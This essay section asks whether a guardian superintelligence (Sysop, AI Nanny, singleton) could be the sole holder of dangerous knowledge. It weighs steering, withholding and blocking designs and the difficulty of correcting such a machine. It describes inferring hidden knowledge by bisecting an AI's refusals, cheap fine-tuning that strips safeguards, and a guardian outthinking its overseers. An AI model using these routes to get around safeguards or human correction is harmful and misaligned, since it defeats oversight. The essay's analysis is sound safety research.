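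## Could a guardian superintelligence be the only holder of dangerous knowledge?

Officials running a permanent programme to search for dangerous ideas would learn the ideas they were trying to contain. A guardian superintelligence might avoid that problem. This is a hypothetical AI with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes, including the building of rival superintelligences, and otherwise leave people alone. If it could recognise every dangerous idea and never passed one on, no human would have to know any of them.

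### The Sysop, the AI Nanny and the singleton

Yudkowsky described an early proposal for a guardian, the "Sysop Scenario", in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The Sysop, short for system operator, would be a superintelligence with reliably benevolent goals that served as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could do as they liked with their own share, with or without its help, as long as they followed a few rules, such as not killing others or upgrading them against their will. Someone who tried to turn their property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error.

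Yudkowsky expected that if everybody built a separate superintelligence, one would eventually attack and absorb everyone without perfect defences. If defences were perfect, a tyrant could torture trillions of artificial minds behind them and nobody could intervene. The guardian superintelligence, which he called the Sysop, would therefore keep an unobtrusive presence everywhere. It would even stop people from creating an AI that could be tormented on a home computer.

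Yudkowsky gave up the scenario within the year, telling a mailing list in December 2001 to consider it "junked". He dropped it because readers kept picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief who grants favours, not because he had decided it was false. In another message that day, he called the scenario a prediction rather than a decision, because the first benevolent superintelligence would judge whether the world needed a Sysop. By 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wanted such a machine to begin by working out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster. MIRI, which he co-founded, now wants governments to halt development. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response.

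The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a weaker, temporary machine, about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control robots, factories and self-driving cars. Its fixed goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its pursuit of its other goals. It would avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals. Within 200 years, a figure he calls arbitrary, it would hand over to a more intelligent AI. The abstract of his 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

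Goertzel now argues for open, decentralised development rather than control by a few companies, governments or armies, according to an interview by Liron Shapira. That position is hard to reconcile with one machine running the world's factories, though an open project could in principle build such a machine.

Bostrom's "singleton" is a broader idea. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, or a superintelligence that people hardly noticed because it only enforced a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, and warned that it could be bad. His 2019 case for global governance and preventive policing relies on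 much of the same reasoning.

### A watcher with no interest in gossip

The main attraction of a guardian is that no person would read anyone's mail. Yudkowsky argued that people fear powerful minds because they have known only human minds, which meddle. A machine with no interest in people's sexual habits, he argued, would leave them as private as if no one were watching. He thought such motives could be as reliable a safeguard as a physical law.

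A little evidence supports him. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk about themselves to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person was.

A guardian would also avoid the dilemma of a human screening agency, which must either risk leaks or keep its specialists apart. One machine could combine knowledge of immunology and chemistry without the risk that a specialist would leak it to impress friends.

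The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why many people would still object. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a slave with a kindly master is not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Yudkowsky's comparison with physical law answers this only if the guardian could not change its mind and people had good reason to believe that. Goertzel argues that power corrupts because of human psychology, so a machine with fixed goals would have no reason to become a dictator. But he was thinking of a machine whose designers wrote down its goals. He accepted that the task might be harder with a system they understood poorly, and today's leading models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, are much closer to that. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most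 of the problems of making any superintelligence benevolent. If so, the Nanny would not give people more time to solve them.

### Three ways to guard an idea

A guardian could steer people away from a dangerous idea, refuse to tell them about it, or let them learn it but stop them from using it. Nielsen's imaginary planet helps compare these designs. Its air is carbon dioxide, and fine magnesium dust covers the ground. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so nobody there has ever seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to strip the oxygen from carbon dioxide (2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C). Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The inhabitants would need to know a good deal of chemistry before the danger stopped seeming absurd, and by then any student could destroy the world.

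A steering guardian would follow the chemists' work and lead them away from combustion, perhaps by offering them more promising problems. It would have to see their notes and conversations, and also their thoughts if they could make the discovery by thinking alone. It could prevent rediscovery if it watched everybody. But steering would work best if nobody noticed it, and Shaheed's account of freedom of thought rules out manipulating people's thoughts.

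A withholding guardian would answer any question except those that led to dangerous knowledge. It would preserve the most privacy because it would see only what people chose to ask, but it would miss anyone who worked out the dangerous part alone. Academics rediscovered GCHQ's secret encryption methods without a superintelligence to help with related problems, and people using this guardian would have that help.

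The guardian's refusals would also help people find the knowledge it was hiding. Suppose one of a million lines of research leads to a dangerous discovery. A chemist could ask for help with half of them at once, use the guardian's response to tell which half contained the dangerous one, and then split that half again. Twenty questions would be enough, since 2^20 is just over a million. The guardian could protect the secret by refusing to discuss a whole block of 1,000 topics, but 999 of them would be harmless.

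A blocking guardian would let chemists publish everything about fire and would put out the sparks. As long as the guardian worked, rediscovery would do no harm. The loss of privacy would depend on how much the dangerous act resembled ordinary activity. A guardian could stop people enriching uranium by watching a limited number of sites and materials, but on the magnesium planet it would have to watch every room where someone might strike a spark.

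| Design | What the guardian must see | What people can keep from it | What happens if people rediscover the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Notes, conversations and perhaps thoughts | Almost nothing | It can divert each of them in time, if it sees everyone |
| Withholding | The questions people ask it | Everything else | The secret is out |
| Blocking | Physical acts and what computers run | Thoughts, and notes on paper | Nothing, while the guardian works |

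The Sysop guards mainly by blocking actions. The AI Nanny has to prevent the development of technologies, so it might have to intervene much earlier and steer research.

The last step in creating a rival superintelligence is running a program, and blocking that step is harder to do without reading people's ideas. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. A guardian could refuse to run programs it could not verify, or run them under observation and stop any that began to learn too well. Either policy would require it to inspect people's computers, which also hold their drafts and diaries. The guardian could monitor only data centres if a rival needed a large one, but it would have to watch nearly every home if Byrnes is right that one gaming card would be enough.

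Blocking also makes people depend on the guardian. After 200 years of blocking, the recipe for fire would be in every textbook on the magnesium planet. If the guardian then failed or retired without a successor, the planet might not last a day. Keeping the recipe secret would at least leave fewer people able to start the fire.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls simple, cheap instructions that would let people end humanity or come close to it "recipes for ruin". In a 2025 essay, he argues that a superintelligence built to seek the truth would find such recipes, if they exist, however well its designers had aligned it with human values. Helpful and dangerous truths are closely related. Quantum mechanics made modern semiconductors and much of molecular biology possible, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have gained the benefits by learning only the safe parts.

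The rest of Nielsen's argument concerns a world with many such machines. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, and progress towards it can be checked against nature, while limits on what a machine may reveal depend on shifting agreement among people. An unrestricted machine is therefore easier to build than a restricted one, and armies, companies and idealists will all have reasons to build one. Removing limits can also be cheap. A group led by Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen concludes that aligned superintelligence is unstable unless a single organisation, which controls the machine or consists of it, rises to "totalitarian dominance".

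The guardian fits that exception, so his argument doesn't show that a guardian would fail. It does show what success would require and why the guardian would be dangerous to own. To recognise that a chemist on the magnesium planet was close to discovering fire, the guardian would have to understand fire. It would also have to stay ahead of the people it watched. Jim Fehlinger pointed out in March 2001 that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients who might conspire against it, and so keep growing as they did. A guardian that explored ahead of human science might find recipes that people would never have found on their own.

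Nobody could steal dangerous knowledge from a Sysop that controlled all matter. The AI Nanny would be more vulnerable, because it would be only moderately superhuman and would run, at least at first, on computers built by people. A thief who copied it would get every dangerous recipe it held. The AI Nanny could delete each recipe after use and work it out again when needed, but a stolen copy could also work out the recipes for the thief. The guardian's builders are a more likely danger than thieves. Anyone who could still change its goals could make it reveal what it knew, so its secrets would be safe from its builders only if they had given up the power to correct it.

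### A refusal that nobody can check

In the *Progressive* case, the American government had to give a judge its reasons, and physicists could show that the secret was already in libraries. A guardian that was the only holder of a secret could not give its reasons to anyone.

Keeping dangerous knowledge from everyone but the guardian weakens the safeguards that Goertzel proposed. His Nanny would avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them. When people must not know, the Nanny has to guess what they would think, and nobody can check the guess against their real opinion. Thoughtful people would also struggle to correct the Nanny if it misjudged an idea they had never heard of.

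The same difficulty arises in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. He imagines that Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B serves what he really wants. Yudkowsky says that no human should claim to know Fred's real wishes once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too ready to run other people's lives. He would allow a machine more latitude. But Fred can check the decision afterwards by opening both boxes, while someone whom the guardian has refused never sees what was withheld. Yudkowsky also thought that a machine should need less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to push humanity into a particular one, which is a reason to prefer a guardian that blocks to one that steers.

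Testers could partly check the guardian's refusals by asking it 300 questions that sound alarming but that they know are harmless. If it answered them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than 1 per cent of such questions, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The test would not show how it handles ideas beyond the testers' understanding, where a guardian would matter most. Human auditors could review its reasons in secret, but each auditor might leak them.

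In his 2026 essay, Nielsen hopes for technical guarantees built into a system rather than reliance on a trusted authority, which he calls "a single point of failure". He mentions methods that would let nuclear inspectors verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. One such method confirms that a warhead matches a genuine one without revealing the design. This requires a genuine warhead for comparison, and there is no equivalent reference sample for a dangerous idea.

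### If the guardian is wrong

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that political theorists should stop asking who should rule and instead ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. The physicist David Deutsch extended this to knowledge in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people will always make mistakes, that they can solve their problems only by creating knowledge, and that they must therefore never destroy the means of correcting mistakes. A sole guardian of dangerous knowledge could destroy those means by wrongly forbidding an idea and the research that would expose the error.

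Bostrom lists some of the ways to correct bad policy that would be missing under a bad singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way. Genetics survived Lysenko partly because biologists in other countries kept working on it. Under a guardian, there would be no country outside its control where such work could continue. If it mistakenly withheld a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, 20 million people could die as a result over the Nanny's 200 years.

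When Fehlinger asked who would correct a Sysop that went wrong, Yudkowsky replied that a benevolent superintelligence would give up the role if it proved harmful or unnecessary. That covers a mistake in the plan but not a mistake in the machine's own judgement, which was Fehlinger's worry. That August, a defender of the Sysop asked on the list what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death, and Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states."

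Popper's method of learning from mistakes works only if people survive them, and on the magnesium planet nobody could have survived the first fire to learn from it. Deutsch's principle is therefore not enough reason to let people try everything, but it is a strong reason to choose the kind of guardian that leaves the most room for argument. Yudkowsky used to challenge critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. If the guardian steers people or withholds knowledge, an easy answer is that they should be able to find out whether it is right. Under a guardian that blocks actions, chemists could still study fire on paper, show that some sparks were safe and ask for a change in the rule.

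A guardian could also keep its secrets for only a limited time. Nielsen observes that nobody prevents fires by making matches safe. By 2014, Americans were instead spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials and alarms. A guardian that found a dangerous virus could similarly prepare a vaccine and then publish both, as cryptographers publish an attack once users have had time to change their ciphers. People could then check whether the secrecy had been justified. This would work only for dangers that have a defence.

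### Models that know less

Training an AI without dangerous knowledge is the nearest practical equivalent to withholding it. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text, after filtering out material on biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool.

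The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so an attacker with more resources might well succeed. In biology, the missing material can also be what legitimate users want. The Arc Institute trained its model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). Evo 2 did very badly when asked to generate viruses that infect humans. Nielsen expects people to undo the omission by training the model further, because gene therapy uses such viruses and the Arc Institute released both the model and its training code.

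Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data might keep it from everyone else's AI, but a guardian would need that knowledge. Even for other AIs, filtering may not work for long, because a filter can remove only dangers that somebody has already recognised, and a much more capable model might work out the missing facts from the rest of science.

Keeping a capable model unreleased is closer to having a guardian, because the knowledge exists and few people can reach it. Anthropic and OpenAI now hold their cryptographic findings this way. But employees can question an unreleased model, and its owners can't stop anyone else from building another. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news. That August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, trained with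 about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November. A guardian would have had to find out what the two graduates were doing and stop them to keep its monopoly.
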